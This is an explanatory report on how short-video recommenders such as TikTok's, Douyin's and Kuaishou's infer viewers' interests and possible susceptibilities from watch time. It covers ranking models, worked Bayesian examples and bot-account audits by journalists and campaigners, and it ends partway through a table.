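# How short-video recommenders learn each viewer's susceptibilities from watch time

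## What does a short-video feed see of its viewer, and what counts as a susceptibility?

Short-video apps play clips one after another, most of them under a minute long. TikTok, launched in 2016, made the format popular, and Instagram (with Reels) and YouTube (with Shorts) have since copied it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts TikTok's users at more than a billion a month.

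People on short-video apps seldom pick what to watch. Software called a recommender chooses what each user sees next by predicting how they will respond. TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, is a stream of clips chosen this way. TikTok (2023) says the feed is fitted to each user's interests and is where most users spend their time.

A recommender needs evidence about a viewer to predict their responses. Because people's attention does not always go where they would like, researchers, journalists and parents worry that in learning what holds a viewer's attention, the software may also learn that viewer's weaknesses.

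### One clip at a time

On an ordinary page of links, such as an online shop, a customer might scroll past forty products and click one. The shop learns something from the click but very little about the other thirty-nine products, because the customer may have rejected them or never looked at them.

On a short-video app, each clip fills the screen, starts by itself, and repeats until the viewer swipes it away. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that a typical user of one of China's largest short-video platforms gets about 400 clips a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends roughly 1.8 hours on the app, or about 16 seconds per clip. They note that the user has to consider every clip at least briefly, whereas an Amazon shopper can ignore a suggested product altogether.

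Other layouts provide less of this evidence. *Crafting Tomorrow*, a 2024 paper on design choices in social media recommendation, compares three layouts: a scrolling list with at most two videos in view, a four-by-four grid of tiles, and a full-screen stream that plays automatically. Videos in the list and the grid start only when the user clicks. A click in the grid gives the recommender one positive response and no response to the other fifteen videos. The technology writer Eugene Wei makes a similar point about feeds like Facebook's, where software cannot determine which of several posts on the screen the reader is looking at. With one clip on screen, Wei (2020) argues in *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, a quick swipe comes close to an outright "no".

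The main measurement is watch time, which is how long a viewer stays on a clip, in seconds or as a share of the clip's length. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on unwanted recommendations, uses the share, expressed as a percentage. Watching twenty seconds of a forty-second clip gives 50%, and two full plays give 200%. In the paper's viewing records, 21% of interactions had no watch time, many others were close to one full play, and some were longer. The zeros are also informative, because the clip was on the screen and the viewer left.

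Watch time is still a rough measure. A phone that someone leaves looping on a kitchen counter produces the record of a fascinated viewer.

Watch time is an implicit signal. Like rewatching or swiping, it comes from behaviour that the viewer does not intend as feedback. Explicit signals are deliberate, such as a like, a follow or a tap on "Not Interested". Recommenders use both kinds, but explicit signals are scarce. In *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan puts the ratio of likes to views on TikTok at roughly 5%. The "Not Interested" button sits in the share menu or behind a long press, and Kaplan and colleagues suspect that many users do not know it exists. Every clip, by contrast, produces implicit signals. In a 2020 account of its recommender, TikTok counted watching a clip from beginning to end among the strong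 signals, as Tech Brew (2020) reported in *TikTok tells us more about "the algorithm"*.

Narayanan thinks TikTok uses a standard recommender and credits the design of the app, which lets viewers skip a bad recommendation with a swipe. But he also sees a drawback in removing the conscious choice of what to watch. He argues that clips that appeal to people's "basest impulses" do relatively well because people will watch them when they turn up but would not click on them. He offers no measurements for this, but if he is right, the full-screen feed collects responses that people can avoid revealing on a page of links.

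### Showing clips in order to learn

A recommender that only repeated its past successes would never learn what else a viewer likes. It has to divide the feed between exploitation, showing clips it already predicts will hold the viewer, and exploration, showing clips to learn what the viewer responds to. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) turns this distinction into a rule that an outsider can apply to a viewing history. The rule counts a clip as exploitation if it connects to something the user did earlier, for instance by sharing a hashtag with a clip the user liked, and as exploration otherwise. These labels are guesses, since only the platform knows why its recommender served a given clip.

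An experiment on the Chinese platform shows how much a recommender can learn from a little exploration. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. It ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of its users, only between 1 and 5 a.m. and only until a user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

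The proposed explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users few celebrity clips, so it had little evidence of how they would respond. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the feed then shifted towards celebrity content. The random assignment makes the rise itself hard to dispute, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct, mainly the changed mix of clips in people's feeds after the campaign ended.

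### Looking in from outside

Few researchers get a platform's cooperation of that kind. Most of the evidence on short-video feeds comes from two other methods.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run scripted or staged accounts and record what the recommender shows them. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, took the idea from tests for hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers résumés under names that suggest different races. In the audit, programs posing as users replace the invented applicants. The Wall Street Journal's bots on TikTok are a well-known example. Kaplan and colleagues ran theirs on emulated Android phones, where an account might watch every cooking clip in full and skip everything else within two seconds. They also copied accounts so that two with the same history could then behave differently, and any later difference between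 their feeds would come from that behavior.

With scripted accounts, the researcher knows exactly what each account did. But because no person is watching, a script that lingers on sad clips can't show whether those clips would worsen a viewer's mood.

In data donation, real users give researchers the viewing history they obtained from the platform. European data protection law gives users a right to their data, and Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, used that right to collect 9.2 million clip views from 347 TikTok users. A TikTok file lists when the user began watching each clip, along with likes, searches, shares and other data. The 347 users left 55% of clips before the end, most of those before the halfway point.

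These records come from real users, but no one controlled the conditions. If a person's feed grows sadder over a month, the file cannot show whether the recommender caused the change or responded to a change in the person's viewing. Sandvig and colleagues anticipated this problem with any audit that only observes users, and added that the result depends heavily on who agrees to take part.

### Interest, susceptibility and harm

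Suppose the feed serves a forty-second clip of a man clearing out his late father's workshop, and three people watch it to the end. A nurse stays because she feels for him. A carpenter stays because he wants to know what one of the tools is for. A student stays because he has felt low for a month, and sad clips keep him watching at two in the morning when he means to be asleep. The recommender gets the same record from all three, which is that they watched 100% of a forty-second clip.

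The carpenter has an interest. He would happily say that he likes this sort of thing, and the nurse probably would too. The student has a susceptibility, which is a trait that makes a person respond strongly to a kind of content in a way they would not endorse or that may harm them. The same sports-betting clip can appeal to an interest in one viewer and a susceptibility in another who is trying to stop gambling.

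Harm is an actual worsening, such as lost sleep, a darker mood or money lost on bets. A susceptibility doesn't always lead to harm. The student's feed might move on to football the next day, or he might find the sad clips a comfort. Harm can also happen without a susceptibility, as when the nurse has a bad night after one brutal clip that would have upset anybody.

The recommender predicts whether a person will stay, and it doesn't need any of these distinctions to do that. The three viewers' feeds may well diverge over the evening as each gets more of what held their attention. The carpenter may get more restored lathes and the student more clips about loneliness, though the software has no category for low mood. Watch time doesn't show whether the student would endorse his own watching. To find that out, somebody has to ask him, or at least notice that he keeps trying to get such clips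 off his feed.

### Weaknesses that a whole species shares

Biologists knew long before smartphones that a stimulus can exploit a weakness. At the end of the 1930s, Nikolaas Tinbergen tested birds with dummies and found that they preferred to brood eggs with exaggerated size, spots and colour, according to the Nobel Prize's page on him. A goose will respond more strongly to a soccer ball near its nest than to an egg. Macmillan's biology textbook gives the likely reason: natural selection favoured geese that retrieved large eggs, and since no egg was ever as big as a soccer ball, there was no selection against responding to objects that size. Such an object is called a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural trigger that draws a stronger response than the real thing. Sweet food is the usual human example, though a more speculative one. People like the sugar in ripe fruit,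 and sweets can contain far more of it than any fruit.

The whole species shares a weakness of this kind. If a soccer ball has an effect on one goose, it can be expected to have the same effect on the next, and a confectioner can sell sweets to strangers for the same reason. But the clips that keep the student watching at two in the morning might bore his flatmate, and might bore him too once the bad month is over. A study of people in general would not have found them. Finding them takes trial and error on him in particular, with a record of what kept him watching. A full-screen feed produces that record automatically.

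### Three claims to keep apart

People who worry about short-video feeds often run three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the recommender needs only a few clips to learn what holds a viewer's attention. Bot accounts are a good way to test this because a researcher can count the clips. But a feed that detects a love of bread-baking within half an hour supports the claim as well as one that detects despair.

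Another claim is that what the recommender learns is sometimes a vulnerability. Testing this requires information about the person, such as whether they were depressed before the feed changed or whether they wanted the clips they got. Researchers can use a bot to show that a feed fills with depressive content after an account lingers on it, but not that the recommender found a vulnerability, because a bot has none.

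The remaining claim is that acting on such knowledge leaves the viewer worse off than a different feed would have. Testing this calls for a comparison between feeds, ideally a randomised one. People in a low mood may seek out sad clips, so finding that heavy viewers of such clips are sadder would not show which came first.

In the sleep-reminder campaign, the recommender apparently learned from very little data, and people stayed up later on the app, which was the habit the platform had meant to discourage. But it seems to have learned that they liked celebrities, which hardly counts as a weakness. Even the harm is inferred, since Luo and colleagues measured hours on the app, not sleep.

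## How do a few seconds of watching become a guess about one person?

At two in the morning, the student with the low mood watches the forty-second workshop clip to the end and swipes. The app records who watched, which clip played and how many seconds he stayed. That record changes what he sees next only if it reaches a model, alters the model's predictions about him, and so reorders the clips the recommender could show him.

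Platforms keep their exact systems secret, but some details are public through engineers' papers, company explanations and documents leaked by employees. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) draws on such material and finds that the big platforms build their recommenders on common principles, as pipelines with several stages. For short video, much of the public detail comes from two Chinese companies: ByteDance, which created TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and Kuaishou, which runs a rival app.

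### From a swipe to a changed prediction

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that learns from users' behaviour while the service is running. The system keeps one log of users' actions, such as clicks and likes, and another of features, the facts the model used to make its predictions, such as the user, the item and the time. A program called a joiner matches entries in the two logs using a key unique to each request.

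The matching is hard because actions can arrive late and out of order. A shopper may buy something days after first seeing it, so the joiner moves features that have waited a long time from memory to disk. On a short-video feed the wait is usually brief, since viewing ends when the person swipes.

The matched pair is a training example that links a set of facts to what the person did. A training program compares the model's prediction with what happened and adjusts the model's numbers to shrink the gap. Most of those numbers belong to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place each user or clip near others with similar viewing patterns.

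Real embeddings can have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the student's embedding is (0.2, 0.3) and the workshop clip's is (0.5, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.34, which a very simple model could treat as a 34% chance that he finishes the clip. He does finish it, so the prediction was 0.66 too low. The training program then moves his embedding towards the clip's by adding, say, a tenth of the error times the clip's numbers, which gives about (0.23, 0.35).

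Finishing the workshop clip also changes the predictions for clips he hasn't seen. For a clip about loneliness with the embedding (0.4, 0.9), his predicted chance of finishing rises from 35% to 41%. For a football clip at (0.9, –0.3), it rises only from 9% to 10%. The predictions change most for clips close to the one he finished. The workshop clip's own embedding also moves slightly towards his, which affects who is shown it next.

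Besides embeddings, the model has a dense network, a set of weights that all users share and that turns embeddings into predictions. Monolith updates the live recommender's embeddings at intervals of minutes. Only a small share of users and items appear in any short period, so it can send just the embeddings that have changed. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each come to about 400 megabytes a minute, whereas a whole model takes up several terabytes. The dense network changes much more slowly, so Monolith sends it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

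On a system like this, the student's own numbers could change while he is still in bed with his phone, but the shared weights that turn them into predictions would stay the same until the next day's update.

### What fast updates are worth

Liu and colleagues tested frequent updates on seven days of public display-ad records. They trained a standard model on the first five days, then replayed the last two, feeding in the new records every five hours, every hour or every half hour. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen ignored one, which is 50% for guessing.

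The average AUC was 79.80% with half-hourly updates and 79.43% with batch training alone, a difference of 37 more correctly ordered pairs in every 10,000. Hourly updates reached 79.78% and five-hourly updates 79.66%, so even updating every five hours gave most of this small gain.

In a seven-day live test, the gain was much bigger: online training improved AUC by between 14.0% and 18.1% compared with batch training. But the test covered only one advertising model, and the paper gives the percentage gains without the AUC values. A model that chooses videos might gain much less. The paper names BytePlus Recommend, a product that ByteDance sells to other businesses, as the place where Monolith runs, and doesn't name TikTok.

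Another result suggests that speed matters less than Monolith's developers had expected. Monolith backs up its training machines only once a day, so a machine that fails can lose a day of learning about the users it stores. They estimated that a service with 15 million daily users spread over 1,000 machines would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 people about every ten days, and they saw almost no loss in model quality. However, average quality across millions of people can hold steady even when the model loses a day's evidence about any one of them.

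A swipe can change a model's predictions without retraining, because newer models also take the viewer's recent history as an input. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes such a model, built at Kuaishou. One input lists the viewer's latest 20 clips, with each clip's length, how long the viewer watched, and whether they liked or disliked it. Another contains 256 clips that drew a strong response from the viewer, and a third compresses a history of up to 100,000 clips. If the app refreshes the list of 20 after every swipe, three sad clips in a row immediately make up 15% of that list.

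### Picking the next clip

The next clip has to arrive almost at once. Kuaishou's system handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has less than half a second for each. Douyin's users post more than 100 million items a day, according to Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* (2026), a Chinese news report on Douyin's online interactive demonstration of its algorithm. No system can examine all of these closely for one viewer, so a retrieval stage first cuts them down to a shortlist with a test that needs little computation, and a ranking stage then uses more computation on each clip that remains.

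Douyin explained its retrieval method in March 2025, when it opened a website about its algorithm. The site followed a three-month government campaign against filter bubbles and other problems on online platforms, so Douyin had reason to present its system in a good light. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025), one network turns facts about the user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each video. The recommender then looks for the videos whose numbers are closest to the user's. Engineers call this a two-tower model, and it does roughly what the student's two-number example did, on a far larger scale.

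The method can match people with videos without any description of what the videos are about. Pandaily's *China's Next Wave*, which covers the same disclosure, reports that Douyin barely relies on hand-made tags for videos or users.

Douyin named Wide & Deep as a design for ranking. Its wide part memorises which things have often occurred together in past data, while its deep part generalises to combinations that have rarely or never occurred. The wide part might learn that people who finish the workshop clip usually finish another one from the same creator, and the deep part could estimate the student's response to a clip uploaded ten minutes ago.

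*Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer ranking model that ByteDance runs on all of Douyin's traffic. The model takes in up to 10,000 of a user's past clips and what the user did with each. For every candidate clip, it weights the past clips by relevance and combines them, repeating this over several layers. It then outputs the probability that the user will finish the candidate. When the model scores a new clip about loneliness for the student, the workshop clip and others like it would get a lot of weight, and last month's football clips would get little.

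Guan and colleagues also predicted whether a viewer would skip a clip quickly or tap through to the creator's page. On Douyin's own records, their model improved AUC over the existing production model by 0.49% for finishing, 0.71% for quick skips and 0.39% for creator-page taps. The gains for finishing grew steadily as they lengthened the history from 500 clips to 10,000, so old viewing still helps. But when they had to shorten histories for training, keeping the most recent clips worked best.

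### One score from several predictions

A feed that shows one clip at a time needs a single ranking, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give a finished clip, a like and a comment.

In December 2021, the New York Times reported on an internal document titled "TikTok Algo 101". An employee had leaked it because they were disturbed by the app's tendency to push "sad" content to users. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic and said its purpose was to explain the system to less technical staff. Gizmodo reprinted the formula that it gave for scoring a video:

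score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times didn't define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, suggests that P is the predicted probability of a response, E is the expected watch time, and V is the value the company puts on that response.

Suppose a like is worth 5 points, a comment 10, a second of watching 0.1 and a play 1 (these values are invented). The recommender predicts that the student has a 90% chance of playing a loneliness clip, a 3% chance of liking it and a 0.2% chance of commenting, and that he will watch for 32 seconds. The clip scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 3.2 + 0.9, or 4.27. For a football clip, the recommender predicts higher chances of a like (12%), a comment (1%) and a play (95%), but only 14 seconds of watching. That clip scores 3.05, so the recommender shows him the loneliness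 clip.

If the company cuts the value of a second to 0.02, the football clip wins by 1.93 to 1.71, even though the predictions about the student haven't changed. The weights are a business decision. According to the document, they served the "ultimate goal" of adding daily active users, which the company pursued through retention (whether people come back) and time spent.

The document is now almost five years old, and it described its formula as highly simplified. It also mentioned adjustments, such as marking down categories the user had already watched that day, to prevent boredom, and marking down videos that beg for likes. Douyin's later explanation is basically similar. BestHub's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a third-party summary, defines a video's priority as the predicted probability of an action times the value of that action. Its list of actions is longer and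 includes saving a video, lingering in the comments and tapping the creator's picture. Responses can also have negative value.

Kuaishou's engineers think this approach has reached its limits. Over time, they had added hundreds of competing goals at different stages of the pipeline, and the hand-tuned weights were inaccurate and the same for every viewer. OneRec instead uses a learned score called the P-Score. A network takes in the viewer and the clip and produces one number, which is trained to predict all the responses together. Engineers still choose how strongly each response counts in training, but the resulting blend can differ from one viewer to the next.

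OneRec also replaces the retrieval and ranking stages with one model, which generates a short code for the next clip. The code has three parts, from coarse to fine, so that similar clips share their first parts. The codes draw on each clip's caption, speech, on-screen text, images and viewing patterns, so a new clip can get a code before many people have watched it.

If the engineers trained this model only on past views, it would learn to copy the old recommender, because people could respond only to what that recommender had shown them. So for a small sample of users, they have the model generate 512 recommendations each, score these with the P-Score, and train the model towards the higher-scoring ones. In another part of its continuing training, they discard the half of the viewing sessions with the shortest play time.

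The *OneRec Technical Report* reports that the system handled about 25% of Kuaishou's requests and raised time spent by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on its Lite version. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that raised watch time by 1.6%. These results come from the company's own tests, and time spent does not measure whether viewers enjoyed the extra minutes or later regretted them.

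### Why raw seconds mislead

Watch time is a flawed measure of interest because long clips can be watched for more seconds. Suppose the student abandons a three-minute clip after 50 seconds and watches a 20-second clip to the end. The clip he abandoned has 30 more seconds of watch time. A recommender that learned only from raw seconds would therefore favor long clips for him and for almost everyone else.

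Using the share of each clip he watched reverses the result, because he watched 28% of the long clip and 100% of the short one. But this measure favors short clips, since twenty seconds is much easier to finish than three minutes. According to BestHub's summary of Douyin's explanation, good mid-length videos have lower completion rates, so ranking only on the probability of a response can put them at a disadvantage.

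A fairer method compares each view with other views of clips of about the same length. Suppose one viewer in five lasts 50 seconds on a three-minute clip, and two in three finish a twenty-second clip. The student's 50 seconds then put him in the top fifth for that length, while finishing the short clip puts him only in the top two-thirds, so the clip he abandoned is better evidence of interest.

Engineers can account for clip length by sorting clips into bands of similar length and training the model to predict how a view's watch time will rank within its band. If the score must be in seconds, they convert the prediction back using the band's typical watch times. Alternatively, they can give the model both clip length and watch time and let it learn the relationship. OneRec's inputs include both.

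This correction improves the estimate of interest, but the feed may still favour long clips. If two clips both rank in the top fifth for their length, the longer one has more seconds of watch time, so a score that rewards seconds will put it first. Whether to favour the longer clip is a decision about the score's weights.

Watch time also has to be corrected for the viewer's habits. Some people let almost everything play to the end, so a clip they finish is almost no evidence of their tastes. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a person with a given taste is to finish the clip than a person without it.

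### Why a few clips can be enough

By the time a new viewer arrives, OneRec has already learned from other viewers which tastes go together. His first evening adds almost nothing to the about 18 billion examples it trains on each day, but the model only has to identify which existing viewers he resembles. In its account of the feed, TikTok says a user may get a video because other people who share their interests liked it.

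A recommender can guess a viewer's taste from very little evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2% of viewers have a taste for despairing clips and finish them 70% of the time, while everyone else finishes them 20% of the time. Suppose also that a million new viewers are each shown three such clips. Of the 20,000 with the taste, 34.3% finish all three, which is 6,860 people. Of the other 980,000, 0.8% finish all three, which is 7,840 people. Finishing all three clips therefore raises the probability that a viewer has the taste from 2% to about 47% (6,860 out of 14,700).

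After two more clips, about 3,360 people with the taste and about 310 without it have finished all five. The probability that a viewer who finished all five has the taste is now about 91%.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule for updating a probability with new evidence. The odds that the viewer has the taste start at 1 to 49. Each finished clip multiplies those odds by 70/20, or 3.5, because people with the taste are 3.5 times as likely to finish. The multiplier is smaller when the groups behave more alike, falling to about 1.7 if people with the taste finish 50% of the time and others finish 30% of the time.

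| Despairing clips finished in a row | Probability of the taste if finish rates are 70% and 20% | Probability of the taste if finish rates are 50% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 47% | 9% |
| 5 | 91% | 21% |
| 8 | over 99% | 55% |

A skip lowers the odds that the viewer has the taste. At finish rates of 70% and 20%, people with the taste skip 30% of the time and others skip 80%, so a skip multiplies the odds by 30/80, or 0.375. If a viewer finishes three clips and then skips one, the probability that he has the taste falls from 47% to about 25%, and a second skip lowers it to 11%. At the closer finish rates of 50% and 30%, a skip multiplies the odds by only about 0.7, so it is weak evidence.

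A recommender can make a confident guess soonest when a viewer finishes several clips in a row, but most people don't. At the 70% finish rate, only 17% of viewers with the taste would finish five in a row. With a typical mix of finishes and skips, the recommender would need about seven despairing clips to reach even odds that such a viewer has the taste. At the closer finish rates, it would need about 45. Researchers can use bot accounts to test how closely real feeds match either figure.

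The example treats every finish as separate evidence, but if a viewer leaves his phone looping unattended, five finished clips have a single cause and should count as about one. The example also starts every viewer at a 2% chance of having the taste, although recommenders have other information. OneRec's inputs include age and gender, and Douyin's demonstration has an "interest clock" that shifts recommendations with the time of day. If 6% of the people watching at 2 a.m. have the taste, three finished clips raise the probability for one of them to 73%.

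A recommender can act on an uncertain guess. When the probability that a viewer has the taste is 2%, the predicted chance that they will finish the next despairing clip is 21%. That chance rises to 43% after three finishes in a row and 58% after four. Zannettou and colleagues' data donors finished about 45% of their clips. On these numbers, another despairing clip is about as likely to be finished as an average clip after three finishes, and more likely after four. A quarter of the viewers who finish four in a row don't have the taste. They will mostly swipe the extra clips away, and the estimated probability that they have the taste will come back down.

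The calculation does not depend on whether a viewer is in despair, and the 2% would include both the nurse and the student. Whether watching reveals what people want is a separate question.

### Choosing clips in response to the last one

The example so far has assumed that despairing clips arrive one after another. They can come close together because the recommender uses the student's last response to choose what to show next. When he finishes one sad clip, the scores of similar clips go up, so he is likely to see another soon. This provides the relevant evidence faster than a random feed would. If one clip in fifty were despairing, a viewer of a random feed would have to get through about 350 clips to see seven, which is most of a day's viewing for the typical user of the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied.

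A recommender can narrow down a viewer's tastes as a player narrows down the answer in twenty questions, by choosing each clip after seeing the last response. Suppose a viewer has one of fifty possible tastes and every response is perfectly clear. Testing the tastes one by one would take about 25 clips on average. If each clip instead appealed to half of the remaining tastes, the recommender would need at most six. Real responses are much noisier, so both methods would take more clips, but the second would still be much faster.

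Some clips are also much more informative than others. If 80% of viewers finish a clip of a puppy falling asleep, whatever else they like, then seeing one viewer finish it doesn't change the odds that they like anything else. The recommender can learn a lot from a clip that most people skip and a few watch twice, even though that clip would score badly for an average viewer.

A recommender can get much of this benefit without planning its questions. It picks the clip with the highest score, observes the response and updates the scores, so each choice depends on the earlier responses. It still needs some exploration so that it doesn't settle too early. Douyin's demonstration includes a slider for random disturbance that changes the recommendations from uniform to varied. TikTok says it deliberately includes some videos that don't match a user's expressed interests.

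### Is it the algorithm or the app?

None of the methods described so far is unique to one company. In his 2022 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that TikTok's recommender is standard too, citing TikTok's own description, leaked documents and outside studies. He also finds it implausible that TikTok's engineers made a breakthrough that nobody else knows about, because companies keep up with this research by taking part in it openly. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, reacted similarly to the leaked document, telling the Times that most of what he had seen "seems pretty normal".

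Narayanan argues that many users feel TikTok knows them unusually well because the app makes bad recommendations easy to skip. Suppose that one recommendation in three is good on both TikTok and YouTube. On TikTok, the viewer swipes past the two bad clips in a few seconds and barely notices them. On YouTube, he has to choose each video, realise that he doesn't want it, and go back to look for another. TikTok's recommender therefore feels much more accurate, even though the two are equally accurate.

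Because a poor recommendation does little harm, TikTok can also explore more. Narayanan thinks that it keeps trying new topics even after it has found some that a user reliably watches. Every new video also seems to get a minimum number of views. According to Tech Brew, TikTok shows a new clip to a small group of users, mixed in with more popular videos, and then to more people if the group responds well. Rival companies could easily make their own systems explore more, but Narayanan thinks they don't because their apps were built around something else. On Instagram, for example, the top creators have spent years building followings and would rebel if follower counts stopped mattering.

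Narayanan's case is strongest on secret technology. It is less clear that the interface and the algorithm can be separated as he suggests. If Wei is right that a full-screen feed gives the software clearer evidence, the layout makes the recommendations more accurate as well as making them feel that way. *What Makes TikTok Tick* also points out that the number of clips matters. The typical user in Luo and colleagues' study got through about 220 clips an hour, while someone who watches ten-minute videos to the end gives a recommender only six responses in that time. An ordinary model with 220 responses could well outperform a better model with six.

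The industry results since 2022 fit Narayanan's view fairly well. Kuaishou rebuilt its whole pipeline and gained between 0.5% and 1.6% in time spent or watched. A 1% gain matters to a company of that size, but it seems too small to explain why one app feels uncanny and another dull. However, these tests compare a new recommender with an already good one, so they don't measure how much personalisation contributes in total. A better test would run the same recommender behind two layouts, a full-screen feed and a page of choices, and compare how quickly its predictions improve.

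If Narayanan is right, any company with a full-screen feed, a standard recommender and enough users to learn from could find the student's late-night taste, just as TikTok can.

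## What did journalists' and campaigners' bot accounts find?

In the invented example, a recommender needed between seven and about 45 despairing clips to reach a 50% probability that a viewer had a taste for them. Anyone with a spare phone can test how a real feed compares. The Wall Street Journal did so in 2021 with more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, and campaign groups and other newsrooms have since run smaller tests, several of them by hand.

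### The bot drawn to sadness

The Journal gave each account a date of birth and an IP address, which tells an app roughly where a user is. It also assigned interests to most of the accounts but never entered them into the app. Software checked each clip's hashtags and images for a match with the account's interests, according to 9to5Mac, which quotes the Journal's July 2021 video. The bot stopped to watch matching clips, sometimes twice, and scrolled past the rest.

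TikTok started each account on very popular clips that its moderators had vetted. It then narrowed the selection towards the account's assigned interest, and the clips' view counts fell. According to the Journal, TikTok fully learned many of the accounts' interests in less than two hours, and some in less than 40 minutes.

One of the Journal's bots, kentucky_96, had sadness and depression as its interests. The 15th clip it saw, less than three minutes in, was a 35-second video about losing people from your life, and the bot watched it twice. Another sad clip, about a breakup, appeared 23 clips later. The bot also kept watching the 57th clip, about heartbreak, and the 60th, about emotional pain.

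After about 80 clips and 15 minutes, the feed filled with clips about relationships and dating, a reasonable but wrong guess at the bot's interests. The bot swiped past clips about missing an ex and moving on, and lingered on clips about depression and anxiety. By clip 224, after about 36 minutes of watching, clips about depression and mental health struggles outnumbered those about relationships. From then on, 93% of the clips the bot saw were about sadness or depression.

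The feed first shifted long before clip 224, after four matching clips that the Journal describes. In the invented example, four finished clips in a row raised the probability of a taste to about 75%, so the timing fits a consistent viewer. The comparison is rough, because the bot may have paused on clips that the Journal left out, and watching a clip twice is stronger evidence than finishing it once.

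Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who worked on YouTube's algorithm, told the Journal that TikTok's algorithm can "learn your vulnerabilities much faster" than other platforms. The test supports his claim about speed but not about vulnerabilities, because the bot, kentucky_96, had none. TidBITS's *Wall Street Journal Video Explores TikTok's Troubling Algorithm* (2021) compares lingering on a clip to staring at a traffic accident, which drivers do without wanting to see more accidents.

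The fall in view counts also means less moderation. *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, a summary by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, notes that users who drift away from the mainstream feed see more disturbing clips that moderators have checked less. Former TikTok executives told the Journal that moderators concentrate on the most popular clips and leave those with few views largely unreviewed. A feed can therefore become more harmful as it becomes more specific, even if the recommender does not favor harmful clips.

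### Accounts posing as teenagers

The Wall Street Journal's *Sex, Drugs and TikTok* (2021), a podcast episode from that September, introduced a second investigation, into what TikTok shows minors. An online copy of the article, *how tiktok serves up sex and drug* (2021), says that 31 of the accounts posed as users aged 13 to 15. Most ran no searches and watched only what the feed offered. The 31 accounts watched roughly 100,000 clips in total, or more than 3,000 each. A person watching 400 clips a day would take about eight days to match one account.

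TikTok showed one account, supposedly belonging to a 13-year-old, at least 569 clips about drug use, addiction and the online sale of drug products. The teenage accounts also saw at least 2,800 clips that their creators had labelled adults-only. These made up only about 3% of everything the accounts watched, but they came in clusters, and in one stretch of 200 clips nearly 40% had the label. IBTimes' *How TikTok's Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops* reports that sexual content at one point made up more than 90% of one account's feed.

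A single theme came to dominate about a dozen of the 31 feeds. That did not happen to the other nineteen or so, even though most of the accounts pursued interests mechanically for thousands of clips. The Journal's article emphasizes the dozen, but the others matter just as much for judging how often a feed narrows this far.

Some feeds narrowed even when the bot had several interests. One such account got hundreds of Japanese cartoons, including 146 in a run of 150 clips. This was probably because the recommender happened to find that interest first. The bot watched every cartoon, so each one made the recommender more likely to show another, and few other clips appeared that could reveal the bot's other interests. A person with several interests would probably have started skipping cartoons long before the 150th clip.

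The Journal sent TikTok a sample of 974 clips about drugs, pornography and other adult content that its teenage accounts had seen. Their creators or TikTok had already taken down 169 of them, and another 255 disappeared after the Journal shared the sample. A TikTok spokeswoman said that most of the clips didn't violate the company's guidelines. She said the app didn't distinguish between clips it showed to adults and to minors, but that TikTok was looking to create a filter for younger users.

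That December, the Journal reported on girls whose feeds had filled with extreme weight-loss content, and tested TikTok with 12 bots posing as 13-year-olds. techyes.pages.dev (2021), which summarizes the report, suggests the findings may explain TikTok's sudden decision to change how its recommender works.

### Likes, usernames and ten-second views

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) is probably the best-known test by a campaign group. Its researchers set up eight accounts with a stated age of 13, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. In each country, they gave a "standard" account a randomly generated female name and a "vulnerable" account a username that included a phrase about losing weight.

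The researchers ran all eight accounts by hand for 30 minutes. Whenever a clip about body image, mental health or eating disorders came up, they watched it for 10 seconds and liked it. They scrolled past everything else immediately. The test measures how TikTok responds to watching and liking together, a stronger signal than the Journal's bots gave.

A clip about suicide reached one of the standard accounts after 2 minutes and 38 seconds, and one about eating disorders came after 8 minutes. On average, the standard accounts received a clip about mental health or body image every 39 seconds, and the vulnerable accounts received one every 27 seconds.

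Those two averages depend heavily on how the categories were defined. "Body image" covered all clips about diets, beauty products and weight loss, including those giving healthy advice, and "mental health" included people talking about their insecurities. The researchers counted clips about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide separately as harmful content, and these were rarer. They did not separate recovery videos from harmful ones, because they often couldn't determine a creator's intent and thought that even well-meant clips could distress a viewer.

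| Clips shown in 30 minutes, total for four accounts | Standard accounts | Vulnerable accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 |
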